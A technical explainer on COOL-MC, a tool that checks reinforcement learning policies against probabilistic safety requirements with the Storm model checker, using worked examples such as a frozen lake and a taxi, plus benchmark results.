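# COOL-MC: combining reinforcement learning with probabilistic model checking

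## Reinforcement learning and model checking before 2022

COOL-MC is an open-source tool that trains decision-making agents by reinforcement learning and then computes the probability that a trained agent meets a formal safety requirement. Dennis Gross, Nils Jansen and Sebastian Junges of Radboud University in the Netherlands and Guillermo A. Pérez of the University of Antwerp built it and presented it at SETTA 2022, a symposium on dependable software engineering. *COOL-MC* (2022) describes how the tool connects two existing programs: OpenAI Gym, then the usual interface between learning agents and their training environments, and Storm, which computes probabilities in models of random systems.

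### Policies and Markov chains

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase its expected total reward. This produces a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is usually a neural network. A memoryless policy considers only the current state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state, while a stochastic policy draws its action at random from a distribution.

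The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It lists the states, the actions available in each state and, for every action, the probability of reaching each possible next state. An MDP also assigns rewards, which are used in training but are not needed for verification, as Gross (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*.

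A hypothetical robot has three states: start, goal and collision. The run ends when the robot reaches goal or collision. At the start, it can choose among three actions, each with its own energy use.

| Action | Energy per attempt | Probability of goal | Probability of collision | Probability of staying at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rush | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| detour | 3 | 0.991 | 0.009 | 0 |
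| creep | 2 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

If the policy is to creep every time, the robot's future depends only on chance. It moves from the start to the goal with probability 0.499, collides with probability 0.001 and otherwise tries again. A policy that fixes every choice in an MDP turns it into a Markov chain, which the COOL-MC papers call the induced DTMC (discrete-time Markov chain).

### Computing a probability and estimating it

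On each attempt, the creeping robot reaches the goal with probability 0.499 and stays put, facing the same odds again, with probability 0.5. Its overall probability x of reaching the goal therefore satisfies x = 0.499 + 0.5x, which gives x = 0.998. A probabilistic model checker does the same for chains with thousands or millions of states, with one unknown and one linear equation for each state. *Quantitative analysis with the probabilistic model checker PRISM* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2005) describes solving such equation systems as the numerical core of the method. Checking whether the robot reaches the goal with probability exactly 1 requires no arithmetic. The checker only has to search the graph of possible moves, and if any of them leads into the collision state, the probability is below 1.

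A model checker can also work on the MDP itself, without fixing a policy. It then solves an optimisation problem to find the best and worst values that any policy could reach. For the robot, these are 0.998 (always creep) and 0.98 (always rush).

In simulation, a tester instead runs the policy many times and counts successes, which gives an estimate with a margin of error. If the robot rushes and its true success rate is 98%, it still has about a 40% chance of succeeding in at least 99 of 100 test runs, so a tester who wants 99% reliability would quite often pass it. More runs reduce the error, but detecting rare events can take a great many. The creeping robot collides in 2 out of 1,000 runs on average, yet a batch of 1,000 runs has about a 13% chance of containing no collisions.

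A model checker covers every possible run, including rare ones. The drawback, as Kwiatkowska and colleagues point out, is state-space explosion. The number of states multiplies with each variable in the model, so ten variables with ten values each allow ten billion combinations. According to Storm's developers, most techniques in the field also need the full model in memory.

Model checking results are also not always exact. Model checkers often solve their equations by repeated approximation, and Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* that the standard version of this procedure is unsound because it can stop too early. Storm therefore also offers sound variants and exact rational arithmetic. In practice the numerical error is small, and an error in the model is a much bigger concern. If the real floor is more slippery than the table assumes,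 the result of 0.998 does not apply to the real robot, even if it is calculated exactly.

### Writing down the requirement

Model checkers need requirements written in a formal language. COOL-MC uses probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), in which a requirement sets a bound on the probability that a statement about a run of the system is true.

- *Eventually*, written ◇. A run satisfies ◇ goal if it reaches the goal at some point. P≤0.01(◇ collision) requires that the robot collide with probability at most 0.01.
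- *Until*, written U. A run satisfies ¬collision U goal if it reaches the goal and no collision happens before that (¬ means "not").
- A step bound. A run satisfies ◇≤3 goal if it reaches the goal within three steps.

The formula P≥0.99(¬collision U goal) requires the robot to reach its goal without colliding first, with probability at least 0.99. In the three-state example, "until" and "eventually" give the same probability because a collision ends the run. If the robot could hit a wall and drive on, the probabilities could differ, because "eventually" (◇ goal) would also count runs that reach the goal after a collision.

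A step bound can reverse the ranking of the two robots. The creeping robot reaches the goal within three steps with probability 0.499 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.87, while the rushing robot has a probability of 0.98 after a single step. Only the rushing robot would meet a requirement of 0.9 within three steps.

Users can also leave out the bound and ask for the probability itself. Gross calls this a PCTL query. Its result is enough to check any bound on the same statement. For example, a policy with P(◇ goal) = 0.82 satisfies a requirement of at least 0.8 but violates one of at least 0.9.

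### Why a collision penalty does not enforce the bound

An alternative is to include safety in the reward. If the robot loses one point per unit of energy and c points for a collision, it loses an average of 1 + 0.02c points by rushing and 3 + 0.009c by taking the detour. Creeping takes two attempts on average, so the robot loses an average of 4 + 0.002c points that way.

For any penalty c below about 167, rushing is optimal. With a penalty of 100, a perfectly trained robot would still rush and would collide twice as often as the requirement allows, even though the penalty is large next to an energy use of 1 to 3 units. Above 167, creeping is optimal. It meets the requirement but uses 4 units of energy, while the detour would meet it with 3. No value of c makes the detour optimal. Gross makes the general point that a penalty only trades collisions off against progress. Whether the chosen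 penalty was high enough depends on the collision probability of the resulting policy, which a model checker computes.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that no single reward function of states and actions can express the objective of maximising one expected reward while keeping a second above a threshold. The exceptions are degenerate cases where no policy exceeds the threshold, every policy meets it, or the two rewards rank all policies identically.

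The theorem depends on Skalse and Abate's definition of "express", which requires the reward to rank all policies in the right order. If the aim is only to make one particular deterministic, memoryless policy optimal, some reward always does it. A designer could reward the robot for taking the detour, for example, but would already have to know that the detour is the right choice. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter definition because learners in complex environments rarely find the optimal policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. The theorem matches the robot's requirement closely but not exactly, because their rewards are discounted over time and the probability of ever reaching a goal is not.

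Planning researchers had long kept the limit on risk separate from the reward. In a chance-constrained MDP, the agent maximises reward while keeping its probability of failure below a set bound. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) explains that such problems are hard because the best action in one state depends on how much risk the policy takes in all the others.

### Existing tools and the gap between them

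By 2022 both fields had mature software. On the verification side, the PRISM language is a text format for probabilistic models; it shares its name with a model checker from the University of Birmingham. A model consists of variables and guarded commands, and each command states when an action is available and what it does with which probability. With s = 0 for the start, 1 for the goal and 2 for a collision, the creep action takes one line:

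```
[creep] s=0 -> 0.499:(s'=1) + 0.001:(s'=2) + 0.5:(s'=0);
```

Storm reads this language. A group at RWTH Aachen University began developing Storm in 2012 and released it as open source in 2017. Its Python interface makes it easy to combine with machine-learning code. Junges, one of COOL-MC's authors, is a core developer of Storm.

*OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) introduced a collection of reinforcement learning environments with a common interface. The agent submits an action, and the environment returns an observation, a reward and a flag that marks the end of the episode. Gym's successor library, *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), now fills this role.

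A Gym environment returns one sampled outcome at a time, but a model checker needs all possible outcomes and their probabilities. Someone therefore has to write a second, formal model of the same environment. A policy trained on one of the two may not fit the other. According to Gross and colleagues, the usual mismatches are in the states, the actions, or even the rewards. For instance, a network trained on screen images of an Atari game cannot take the handful of integers in a PRISM model as input.

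The other obstacle Gross and colleagues name is that methods for verifying deep policies required different algorithms, data structures and abstractions depending on a network's architecture and size, so a researcher who changed the network might also have to change the verification method. To their knowledge, no mature tool tightly integrated exact model checking with state-of-the-art deep policies. COOL-MC avoids the dependence on architecture and size by treating the network as a black box and querying it for an action in each state the policy can reach.

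### Neighbouring approaches

Shielding, another approach to the same problem, intervenes while the agent acts. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield in advance from a temporal-logic specification and a coarse model of the environment. During and after training, the shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. The guarantee is strong, but this kind of shield cannot allow small risks. Every action of the example robot can end in a collision, so a shield against collisions would have to block them all. Jansen and Junges had themselves worked on probabilistic shields, which tolerate some risk. COOL-MC does not intervene in training and instead checks the trained policy.

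*Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool of the same name that translates a temporal-logic goal into a reward. For nearly all of its built-in translations, a policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of meeting the goal, and an internal model checker can confirm the result. This is consistent with the argument about penalties, because maximising a probability is a different task from keeping it above a bound at the lowest cost. For the example robot, Mungojerrie's approach would select creeping, which meets the goal with probability 0.998, over the lower-cost detour.

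Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, handle continuous states, such as real-valued positions and speeds, which COOL-MC cannot. They group infinitely many states into finitely many regions and bound the probability of each action within a region. This gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps. The policy is safe in the model if that bound is below the permitted risk. If the bound is above it, the result is inconclusive and a finer grouping is needed. To bound the action probabilities, they encode the network as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Gross and colleagues object that this limits the types of network the method can handle. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning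 Policies*, add that such methods scale poorly to networks with many layers and neurons.

The tool most similar to COOL-MC is MoGym, also from 2022. It turns formal models into Gym environments, trains agents on them and then assesses the agents by statistical model checking, which simulates many runs and reports an estimate with a confidence interval. This takes little memory but introduces sampling error, which Storm's computation avoids. Gross and colleagues consider the main difference to be two features that MoGym lacks. COOL-MC can check permissive policies, which allow several actions in a state and so yield a lower and an upper bound on the probability. It also supports feature remapping, which changes the value of a state variable before passing it to the policy, without changing the environment.

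## How the 2022 tool trains a policy and checks it

COOL-MC needs a PRISM model of the environment and a property written in PCTL. A Gym environment is optional. Gross and colleagues intended the tool for an engineer who writes the model and the requirement, trains a policy, and wants to know at any stage of training whether the policy meets the requirement.

If a Gym environment exists, the agent can train there, and COOL-MC then checks the policy in the PRISM model. The tool does not check that the two environments match. It only requires the policy to accept the PRISM model's states as input, and the probability COOL-MC computes always refers to the PRISM model.

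### Training on a PRISM model

If no Gym environment is available, COOL-MC wraps the PRISM model so that an agent can train on it as if it were one. The wrapper uses a simulator that comes with Storm and works directly from the text of the model. For the three-state robot, the simulator would find the commands whose condition s=0 holds and let the agent choose one. If the agent chose to creep, the simulator would draw one of that command's three outcomes at random and return the new state and the reward. According to stormpy's *Working with Simulators*, a guide to Storm's Python interface, simulators that hold the whole model in memory are fast but limit the size of the model. The text-based simulator only has to keep track of the current state, so an agent can train on a model too large for Storm to build.

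A neural network usually has one output per action and can pick any of them in any state, but a PRISM command applies only where its condition holds. An agent that picks an unavailable action during training receives a penalty, whose size the user sets. COOL-MC's documentation advises modellers to make every action available in every state if possible, because this improves training.

The 2022 version included four learning algorithms. Q-learning keeps a table of the estimated future reward for each action in each state, and deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network. Hill climbing and REINFORCE adjust the policy directly, in small steps that tend to increase the reward. REINFORCE learns a stochastic policy. Gross and Spieker explain that the 2022 tool made this policy deterministic for the check by always taking the most probable action. Users can also add their own algorithms.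 All the experiments in the 2022 paper used deep Q-learning.

COOL-MC stores its experiments with MLflow, a platform for managing machine-learning projects. Each training run receives an ID, which the user passes to a later command to check the policy or continue training it. A web interface shows training progress and compares policies.

### Keeping the best agent

The tool has three modes. `openai_training` trains an agent in a Gym environment, and `rl_model_checking` checks a trained policy. `safe_training` trains an agent in the PRISM model and runs the model checker at intervals, by default every 100 episodes. In this mode, the user supplies a property and a direction. With `Pmin=? [F WATER=true]`, where F is the PRISM notation for ◇, COOL-MC saves a new agent only if it has a lower probability of falling into the water. With `Pmax`, it saves a new agent only if the probability is higher,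 which suits goals such as finishing two taxi jobs.

In `safe_training` mode, the reward alone determines how the agent changes, and the model checker only decides which versions to keep. Training may never produce a safe policy, so the best agent the mode finds may still violate the requirement. Methods that intervene in the learning itself came later. Gross (2026) notes in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* that the tool gained support for safe reinforcement learning only after the original publication.

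Selecting agents this way still has an advantage over selecting them by simulation. If a tester simulates ten agents and keeps the one with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high because the agent was probably a little lucky. Storm's results contain no sampling error, so choosing the best of ten does not inflate them.

Selecting a policy by property takes longer because every check has to build a new Markov chain. The documentation therefore recommends training on the reward alone until the reward reaches an acceptable level and only then switching to selection by property.

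### Building the Markov chain

COOL-MC builds the induced Markov chain step by step, without first building the full MDP:

1. Start with the initial state.
2. Pass the values of its variables to the policy, which returns one action.
3. Look up that action in the PRISM model and add its possible next states to the chain, with their probabilities. Ignore all other actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every state that is new to the chain.
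5. When no new states remain, pass the chain to Storm, which computes the probability of the property.

For step 3, Storm can call an outside function while it generates a model to check whether it should expand a given action in the current state. Storm's documentation calls this an action mask. In COOL-MC, the function runs the policy and allows only the action that the policy picks. The 2026 sepsis paper also lists the procedure as pseudocode, refined to skip states that are irrelevant to the property.

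A trained network may still pick an unavailable action during the check, in which case COOL-MC takes the first available action in alphabetical order, as Gross describes in the work on weight-space programming. The computed probability therefore applies to the network combined with this fallback rule. For example, a taxi's network might try to pick up a passenger where there is none, which the model doesn't allow. The taxi might then drive east because "east" comes early in the alphabet, and this could help it. If the network is deployed with a different fallback, or with none, the policy is different from the one Storm checked.

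COOL-MC treats the network as a black box, so this procedure works with a network of any size or type, and would work just as well with a lookup table. Two networks that pick the same actions produce the same chain, although a larger network takes longer to return an answer.

The policy must be memoryless, because one query per state would not be enough if it could pick different actions in the same state depending on earlier events. The actions must also be discrete, so that each one corresponds to a command in the model. The computing resources required depend mainly on the number of states the policy can reach.

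### A worked example: the frozen lake

Frozen Lake is a Gym environment in which an agent crosses a 4×4 grid of ice to reach a frisbee. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability 1/3 and slips in each of the two perpendicular directions with probability 1/3. If a move would take it off the grid, it stays where it is. In the map in the Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, the agent starts in cell 0 at the top left, and four cells are holes.

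Gross and colleagues trained a deep neural network for 100,000 episodes in the Gym version of the lake and then checked it in a PRISM model of the same lake. The policy below is reconstructed from the results they report and is the only memoryless deterministic policy that fits all of them.

```
 0  left     1  up       2  up       3  up
 4  left     5  HOLE     6  left     7  HOLE
 8  up       9  down    10  left    11  HOLE
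12  HOLE    13  right   14  down    15  FRISBEE
```

Many of these moves look odd because they point at the edge of the lake or away from the frisbee. In cell 4, for example, an agent that moves left can only stay put or slip up or down, so it cannot slide right into the hole at 5. Cell 6 lies between two holes, and every action there carries at least a 1/3 risk of falling into one.

The construction starts in cell 0, where the policy moves left. Both the intended move and the slip upwards hit the edge, so the agent stays in cell 0 with probability 2/3 and slides to cell 4 with probability 1/3. From cell 4, it can stay, return to cell 0 or slide to cell 8. Repeating this step for each new cell adds the rest of the eleven safe ice cells, the hole at 5, the frisbee, and an end state, 16, that follows a fall or a success. The chain has 14 states and 34 transitions, the same numbers that Gross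 and colleagues report. It leaves out the holes at 7, 11 and 12 because this policy cannot reach them.

Let x₁₀ be the probability of eventually reaching the frisbee from cell 10, and so on for the other cells. From cells 0, 4 and 8, the agent always reaches cell 9 sooner or later, and it cannot fall in on the way. From cells 1, 2 and 3, it always slides back to cell 0 eventually. These six cells therefore have the same value as cell 9, here called a. Five equations remain, each multiplied by 3 to remove the fractions:

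```
cell 9:    3a   = x₁₃ + a + x₁₀
cell 10:   3x₁₀ = a + x₆ + x₁₄
cell 6:    3x₆  = 0 + a + x₁₀
cell 13:   3x₁₃ = x₁₄ + a + x₁₃
cell 14:   3x₁₄ = x₁₄ + x₁₃ + 1
```

The 0 stands for the hole and the 1 for the frisbee. The last two equations give x₁₃ = (1 + 2a)/3 and x₁₄ = (2 + a)/3. Substituting for x₆ and x₁₄ in the equation for cell 10 gives x₁₀ = (2 + 5a)/8. The equation for cell 9 then becomes

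2a = (1 + 2a)/3 + (2 + 5a)/8,

which simplifies to 17a = 14. The agent reaches the frisbee with probability 14/17, or about 0.82. Every run ends with probability 1, so the agent falls in with probability 3/17, which rounds to the published 0.18. From cell 10, the probability of success is 13/17, which matches the published 0.76.

The calculation also shows that the probability of success from cell 13 is 15/17, because the agent can slip back up to cell 9 and go on from there to cells 10 and 6. This corrects the statement by Gross and colleagues that the agent stays safe for the rest of the way once it has moved down from cell 9.

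No policy can reach the frisbee with a higher probability than this one. Gross later used Storm to compute the maximum probability over all policies and got 0.822. This is slightly below 14/17 (0.824) because the model Storm checked uses 0.33 instead of 1/3 for the intended direction.

So 0.18 is the lowest risk of falling in for any policy that is certain to finish. A policy that always moves up has no risk, because it stays in the top row forever, but it never reaches the frisbee. It would still get a perfect score under `Pmin=? [F WATER=true]`, the property that COOL-MC's documentation uses in its example of retraining an agent on this lake. Maximising the probability of reaching the frisbee avoids favouring such a policy.

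The average reward during training was much lower than the probability from the check. An episode earns a reward of 1 if the agent reaches the frisbee and 0 otherwise, and the best average over 100 consecutive training episodes was 0.56. One reason is that the agent was still exploring and chose at least 10% of its actions at random. Another is that Gym stops each episode after 100 steps, whereas the property ◇ frisbee has no time limit. The reconstructed policy takes about 49 steps on average, so some of its runs would exceed Gym's limit. To check whether the agent arrives in time, an engineer would have to add a step bound to the property.

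### Lumping fuel levels together

The frozen lake agent always observes its exact position. Real sensors are often less precise, and COOL-MC can change what a policy observes in two ways without retraining it. Gross and colleagues demonstrate both on a taxi's fuel gauge.

The taxi drives around a 5×5 grid and must complete two jobs, each of which involves picking up a passenger and dropping them off. In Gross's description of the model, every action outside the gas station uses one unit of fuel, and leaving the station refills the tank to 10 units. A single job from the starting position uses a full tank, so the taxi must refuel at least twice to complete both. Gross and colleagues trained two policies, B for 37,000 episodes and C for 60,000. With a 10-unit tank and an accurate gauge, policy C completes both jobs with probability 1 and never runs out of fuel.

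Feature abstraction covers the case in which the gauge cannot tell certain levels apart. Write each state as a pair (q, i), where i is the fuel level and q is everything else, and let π(q, i) be the action of the original policy. The user divides the fuel levels into groups, and K(i) is the group that contains i. The new policy τ allows every action that π would take at any level in the group:

τ(q, i) = { π(q, k) : k ∈ K(i) }

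Suppose the group is levels 8, 9 and 10, and at some position π heads for the passenger at levels 9 and 10 but for the gas station at level 8. τ allows both actions there at all three levels, which makes it a permissive policy. Applying τ leaves some choices open, so COOL-MC obtains a smaller MDP instead of a Markov chain. Storm then computes the minimum and maximum probability over all ways of making those choices.

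The original policy's result lies between these two values. Since i belongs to K(i), π(q, i) is always one of the allowed actions, so π is one of the policies over which Storm takes the minimum and maximum.

But the bounds can be very loose, because Storm may choose a different action from the group in every state, including combinations that π would never produce. If the group covers fuel levels from 4 to 10, the worst case can include heading for a distant passenger with 4 units left, although π would do so only with a full tank. The minimum probability of completing both jobs could then be 0 even if π always completes them. The maximum can also be higher than π achieves. A wide interval therefore does not show that π is bad, though a narrow one is informative.

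Gross and colleagues varied the lowest level in the group, which they call the starting range, while keeping the highest at 10. The minimum and maximum moved closer together as the starting range rose. The definition implies this because a higher starting range puts fewer levels in the group. A group that contains only level 10 changes nothing, so both bounds equal the exact value for π.

### Changing the reading on the gauge

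For feature remapping, the user defines a function μ that assigns to each true fuel level the reading that the policy receives. The new policy is

τ(q, i) = π(q, μ(i)).

In the paper's example, μ changes fuel levels 6 through 10 to 6 and leaves lower levels unchanged. The taxi still has a 10-unit tank and burns fuel as before, but the policy receives a 6 whenever the level is between 6 and 10. The user either lists the replacements in a file or gives a few permitted values on the command line, in which case COOL-MC maps every other value to the closest permitted one.

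The remapped policy still picks exactly one action in each state, so it produces a Markov chain, and checking that chain gives a single probability. This probability is exact for the remapped policy but does not bound the original policy's probability. For example, at fuel level 10, the taxi now does what π would do at level 6. It may refuel earlier than necessary and be safer, or it may keep returning to the gas station and never finish a job.

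If μ only replaces a level with another from the same group, the remapped policy always picks an action that the permissive policy allows. The minimum and maximum for the group 6 to 10 therefore bound the result of reading all five levels as 6, as well as the result of a faulty gauge that jumps at random within the group. Feature abstraction bounds the effect of every such error, while feature remapping gives the exact effect of one particular error.

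Gross and colleagues compared three set-ups for policies B and C. In each, they computed the probability of completing both jobs and the probability of running out of fuel:

- **A smaller tank.** They changed the tank's capacity in the PRISM model, from 4 to 10 units, and left the policies unchanged. This tests whether a policy trained for one car would work in another.
- **A remapped gauge.** They kept the 10-unit tank and varied the highest level that the policy could read, again from 4 to 10. A manufacturer might do this to use a single policy with a "virtual" tank size and save on design or hardware costs.
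- **Both changes.** They fixed one remapping and tested it with tanks of different sizes.

A smaller tank reduces the taxi's actual fuel, while a remapped gauge leaves it with reserve fuel that the policy does not take into account. Combining the two shows how one fixed remapping performs across a range of cars. None of the three set-ups requires retraining.

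## The first benchmarks and the limits on size and policy type

COOL-MC can check a policy only if the policy's Markov chain fits in the computer's memory. Gross and colleagues therefore compared the size of each chain with the size of the full MDP behind it, using a laptop with 8 GB of memory. These are four of their environments, with times in seconds:

| Environment | MDP states | MDP transitions | Chain states | Chain transitions | Build time | Check time |
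|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 39,608 | 252 | 507 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Stock market | 14,760 | 89,506 | 130 | 377 | 0.3 | 0 |
| James Bond | 172,032 | 3,182,592 | 159,744 | 1,105,920 | 1,997 | 0.28 |
| Collision avoidance 10×10 | 1,077,628 | 118,595,768 | 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 | 3,106 | 226 |
| Collision avoidance 11×11 | 1,885,813 | 211,956,692 | 1,771,561 | 52,433,826 | 3,909 | 314 |
| Collision avoidance 12×12 | 3,148,444 | 359,797,152 | 2,985,984 | 89,198,366 | 6,619 | failed |

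The taxi's chain contains 3% of the states in its MDP, because a taxi that follows one fixed rule encounters few of the possible combinations of position, passenger and fuel level. In the stock market benchmark, where the agent buys and sells shares to increase its capital, the chain contains less than 1% of the MDP's states.

James Bond is a simplified Atari game in which each state is an image of 3×6 pixels. The policy's chain still has 93% of the states but only about a third of the transitions. This fits the game's three actions, because the policy picks one of them in each state. A state drops out only if the policy's actions never lead to it, so few states drop out when much of the environment moves regardless of what the agent does.

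### Collision avoidance

In collision avoidance, an agent and two obstacles move around a grid, and the run ends when the agent hits an obstacle. In these tests, the agent failed to move with probability 0.1 at each step. Storm ran out of memory on the full 10×10 model. With a trained policy, COOL-MC built the chain in 52 minutes, and Storm checked it in under four minutes.

The three chains have exactly 10⁶, 11⁶ and 12⁶ states. A grid with sides of length n has n² cells, so there are n⁶ ways to place three objects on it. The policy therefore seems to leave every arrangement of the agent and the obstacles reachable. Almost all of the reduction came from removing the choice of action, since the agent has four actions and the number of transitions fell by a factor of four.

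Because the model grows with the sixth power of the grid's side, that fourfold saving allows a side only 1.26 times as long (the sixth root of 4), roughly the step from 9×9 to 11×11. COOL-MC handled the 11×11 grid. At 12×12 it built the chain, but the check failed.

Gross and colleagues computed the expected number of steps before a collision as 471 on the 10×10 grid and 546 on the 11×11 grid. Because both values are finite, the probability of ever colliding is 1 on both grids and would not have shown this difference. The policy was trained on a 5×5 grid where every move succeeded, so the figures describe how it performs in unfamiliar conditions.

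COOL-MC's documentation reports a different run of the same 10×10 model, using a policy trained for only two episodes. The resulting chain had 100,000 states, took 96 seconds to build and gave an expected 291 steps before a collision. The state count is exactly 10⁵, as it would be if the agent moved along a single row or column while the obstacles moved freely. A network with so little training may well pick the same action nearly everywhere.

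The documentation presents this run as evidence that COOL-MC can check models too large for Storm alone. That conclusion is right, but the tenfold reduction in states came from a policy that had barely learned anything. The better-trained policy survived longer, and its chain was ten times larger. The size of the full MDP therefore does not reliably predict whether a particular policy's chain will fit in memory.

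Larger models can still produce small chains. In 2026, Gross modelled a blood bank's platelet orders with an MDP of 1,684,220 states, and the trained policy's chain had 5,209, or 0.3% as many.

### Build time and memory

Gross and colleagues report that building the chain is COOL-MC's bottleneck. In the James Bond benchmark, building the chain took 33 minutes and checking it took less than a third of a second. COOL-MC uses less memory than Storm does on the full model, but building takes longer because COOL-MC expands the chain state by state and queries the policy at each state. Once the chain is built, the check runs at about Storm's usual speed.

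Build time also depends on how long the policy takes to compute an action. In *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross (2025) compared neural-network policies with quantum-circuit policies, which he simulated on a classical computer. In a road-crossing game, both produced chains with 496 states and 2,080 transitions. Building and checking the chain took 4 seconds with the neural network and 84 seconds with the simulated circuit.

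Waiting longer lets a slow build finish but does not solve a shortage of memory. On the 12×12 grid, COOL-MC built the complete chain in almost two hours, but Storm did not have enough memory to check it on that laptop.

### Policies that choose at random

The 2022 tool reduced a stochastic policy to its most probable action in each state. This is correct only if the agent also chooses its actions that way in use. If the agent still samples its actions at random, the tool has checked a different policy.

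Gross and Spieker (2024) removed this restriction. Their method first builds the part of the MDP that the policy can reach, keeping every action to which the policy gives a probability above zero. It then combines these actions into a Markov chain. If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and Tr(s, a, s′) is the probability that this action leads to s′, the chain moves from s to s′ with probability

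P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Tr(s, a, s′).

Suppose the three-state robot creeps with probability 0.7 and rushes with probability 0.3. On each attempt:

- It reaches the goal with probability 0.7 × 0.499 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.6433.
- It collides with probability 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.0067.
- It stays at the start with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

The robot's overall probability of reaching the goal is 0.6433 / 0.65, or about 0.9897. The 2022 method would have checked a robot that always creeps and returned 0.998, so the real robot would have passed a requirement of 0.99 that it violates.

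Gross and Spieker compared three checks on policies trained with PPO, a common learning algorithm that produces stochastic policies. The first check used only the policy's most probable actions, and the second used its full action distribution. The third, a full-model check, ignored the trained policy, and its values below are maximums over all policies. The times include building and checking the model.

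| Query | Most probable action | Stochastic policy | Full-model check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cross the road safely | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) | 1 (496 states, 0.06 s) |
| Crazy Climber: collide | 0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) | 1 (40,960 states, 0.4 s) |
| Avoidance: collide within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) | 1 (15,625 states, 2 s) |

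Crazy Climber is a simplified Atari game in which the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects. The player is never hit if it always takes the most probable action, but is certain to be hit eventually if it draws its actions at random.

Both results can be true of the same network because the query has no time limit. A player with a 0.1% risk of collision at every step survives 1,000 steps with probability 37% and 10,000 steps with probability below 0.01%. As long as the risk keeps recurring and the run has no safe ending, the probability of a collision approaches 1. The result therefore doesn't show how long the player lasts. A query with a step bound, or one for the expected number of steps before a collision, would show this.

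In the other two environments, taking the most probable action and following the stochastic policy give the same results to the published precision, which was not predictable from the chains. In avoidance, the chain for the most probable action has 625 states, the number of ways to place two obstacles on a 5×5 grid, which suggests that the agent stays in one cell. The stochastic agent can reach every cell but is just as likely to collide within 100 steps.

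### The cost of checking a stochastic policy

All three stochastic chains have as many states as the full MDP. Gross explains in his work on quantum policies that such policies typically give every action at least a small probability, so the same states remain reachable. Only the number of transitions falls, because two actions that lead to the same next state share one transition in the chain. In avoidance, it falls from 1,529,185 to 892,165.

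The stochastic check also took 1,325 seconds in avoidance, while the full-model check took 2 seconds. The two checks measure different things. In Freeway, the full-model check shows that at least one policy always crosses the road safely, while the stochastic check shows that the trained policy succeeds 70% of the time.

An engineer can often save time by running the full-model check first, if the model fits in memory. If even the worst policy meets the requirement, the engineer doesn't need to check the trained policy. If even the best policy violates it, more training cannot help. The answer depends on the trained policy only when the best policy meets the requirement and the worst violates it.

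The full-model check also shows that the platelet policy was far from optimal. It had a 2.9% chance of running out of stock within 200 steps, while the best possible policy had a chance of about 3 in 10 billion. When the full model fits in memory, a model checker can compute the optimal policy itself, which weakens the case for training a network. Gross justifies COOL-MC by arguing that more detailed models soon become too large for this, while the chain of a single policy remains manageable for longer. The platelet chain supports this argument, but the argument is much weaker for stochastic policies because their chains keep nearly all of the states.

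### Memory, finite states and the model itself

Support for stochastic policies did not remove the other conditions. The policy must still be memoryless, which excludes recurrent networks because they carry information from one step to the next. Modellers can sometimes avoid this problem by storing the relevant history in an extra state variable, but this makes the model larger.

The environment must be memoryless too. The probabilities in an MDP depend only on the current state and action, so Gross could not model quantum noise that changes over time, such as thermal relaxation.

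States and actions must also be finite, so continuous quantities need rounding, and finer rounding means more states. The platelet model counts stock in batches of four units and cuts off daily demand at 20 batches. Gross notes that the cut-off slightly distorts the probabilities of very high demand. The distortion matters little for a risk of 2.9%, but a risk of 3 in 10 billion depends on such rare events and should not be taken as a forecast for a real blood bank.

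The model's accuracy is the hardest condition to check because COOL-MC does not compare the PRISM model with the agent's training environment. For the quantum policies, Gross calls the results exact only when the model's noise matches the training noise. For a policy trained on physical hardware, whose noise is partly unknown, he treats the model as an idealised approximation.

In his November 2026 work on weight-space programming, Gross again restricts the method to memoryless, deterministic policies in PRISM environments and says the numbers of states and transitions limit the size of the models. The largest model in those experiments had 16,496 states.

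### Sampling from a simulator instead

Many environments have no formal model. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) argue in *PyDSMC* that this makes tools such as COOL-MC and MoGym impractical for most AI benchmarks. (Timo Gros is a different researcher from Dennis Gross.) The usual benchmarks are simulators, such as Atari games or the robots in the physics engine MuJoCo, and COOL-MC cannot turn a simulator into a formal model.

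Their alternative is statistical model checking, the sampling method that MoGym also uses. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes it as a way to avoid state-space explosion, but notes that the version then available for neural policies still needed a formal model. PyDSMC needs no formal model and works with any environment that follows the Gymnasium interface. By default, it samples until its estimate is within ±5% with 95% confidence.

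The number of runs depends on the precision required, not on the number of states. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the methods in PyDSMC, guarantees an estimate within ±ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ after

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. At 95% confidence, a margin of 2.5 percentage points takes about 2,950 runs, whether the environment has 17 states or infinitely many. A margin of 0.1 percentage points takes about 1.8 million.

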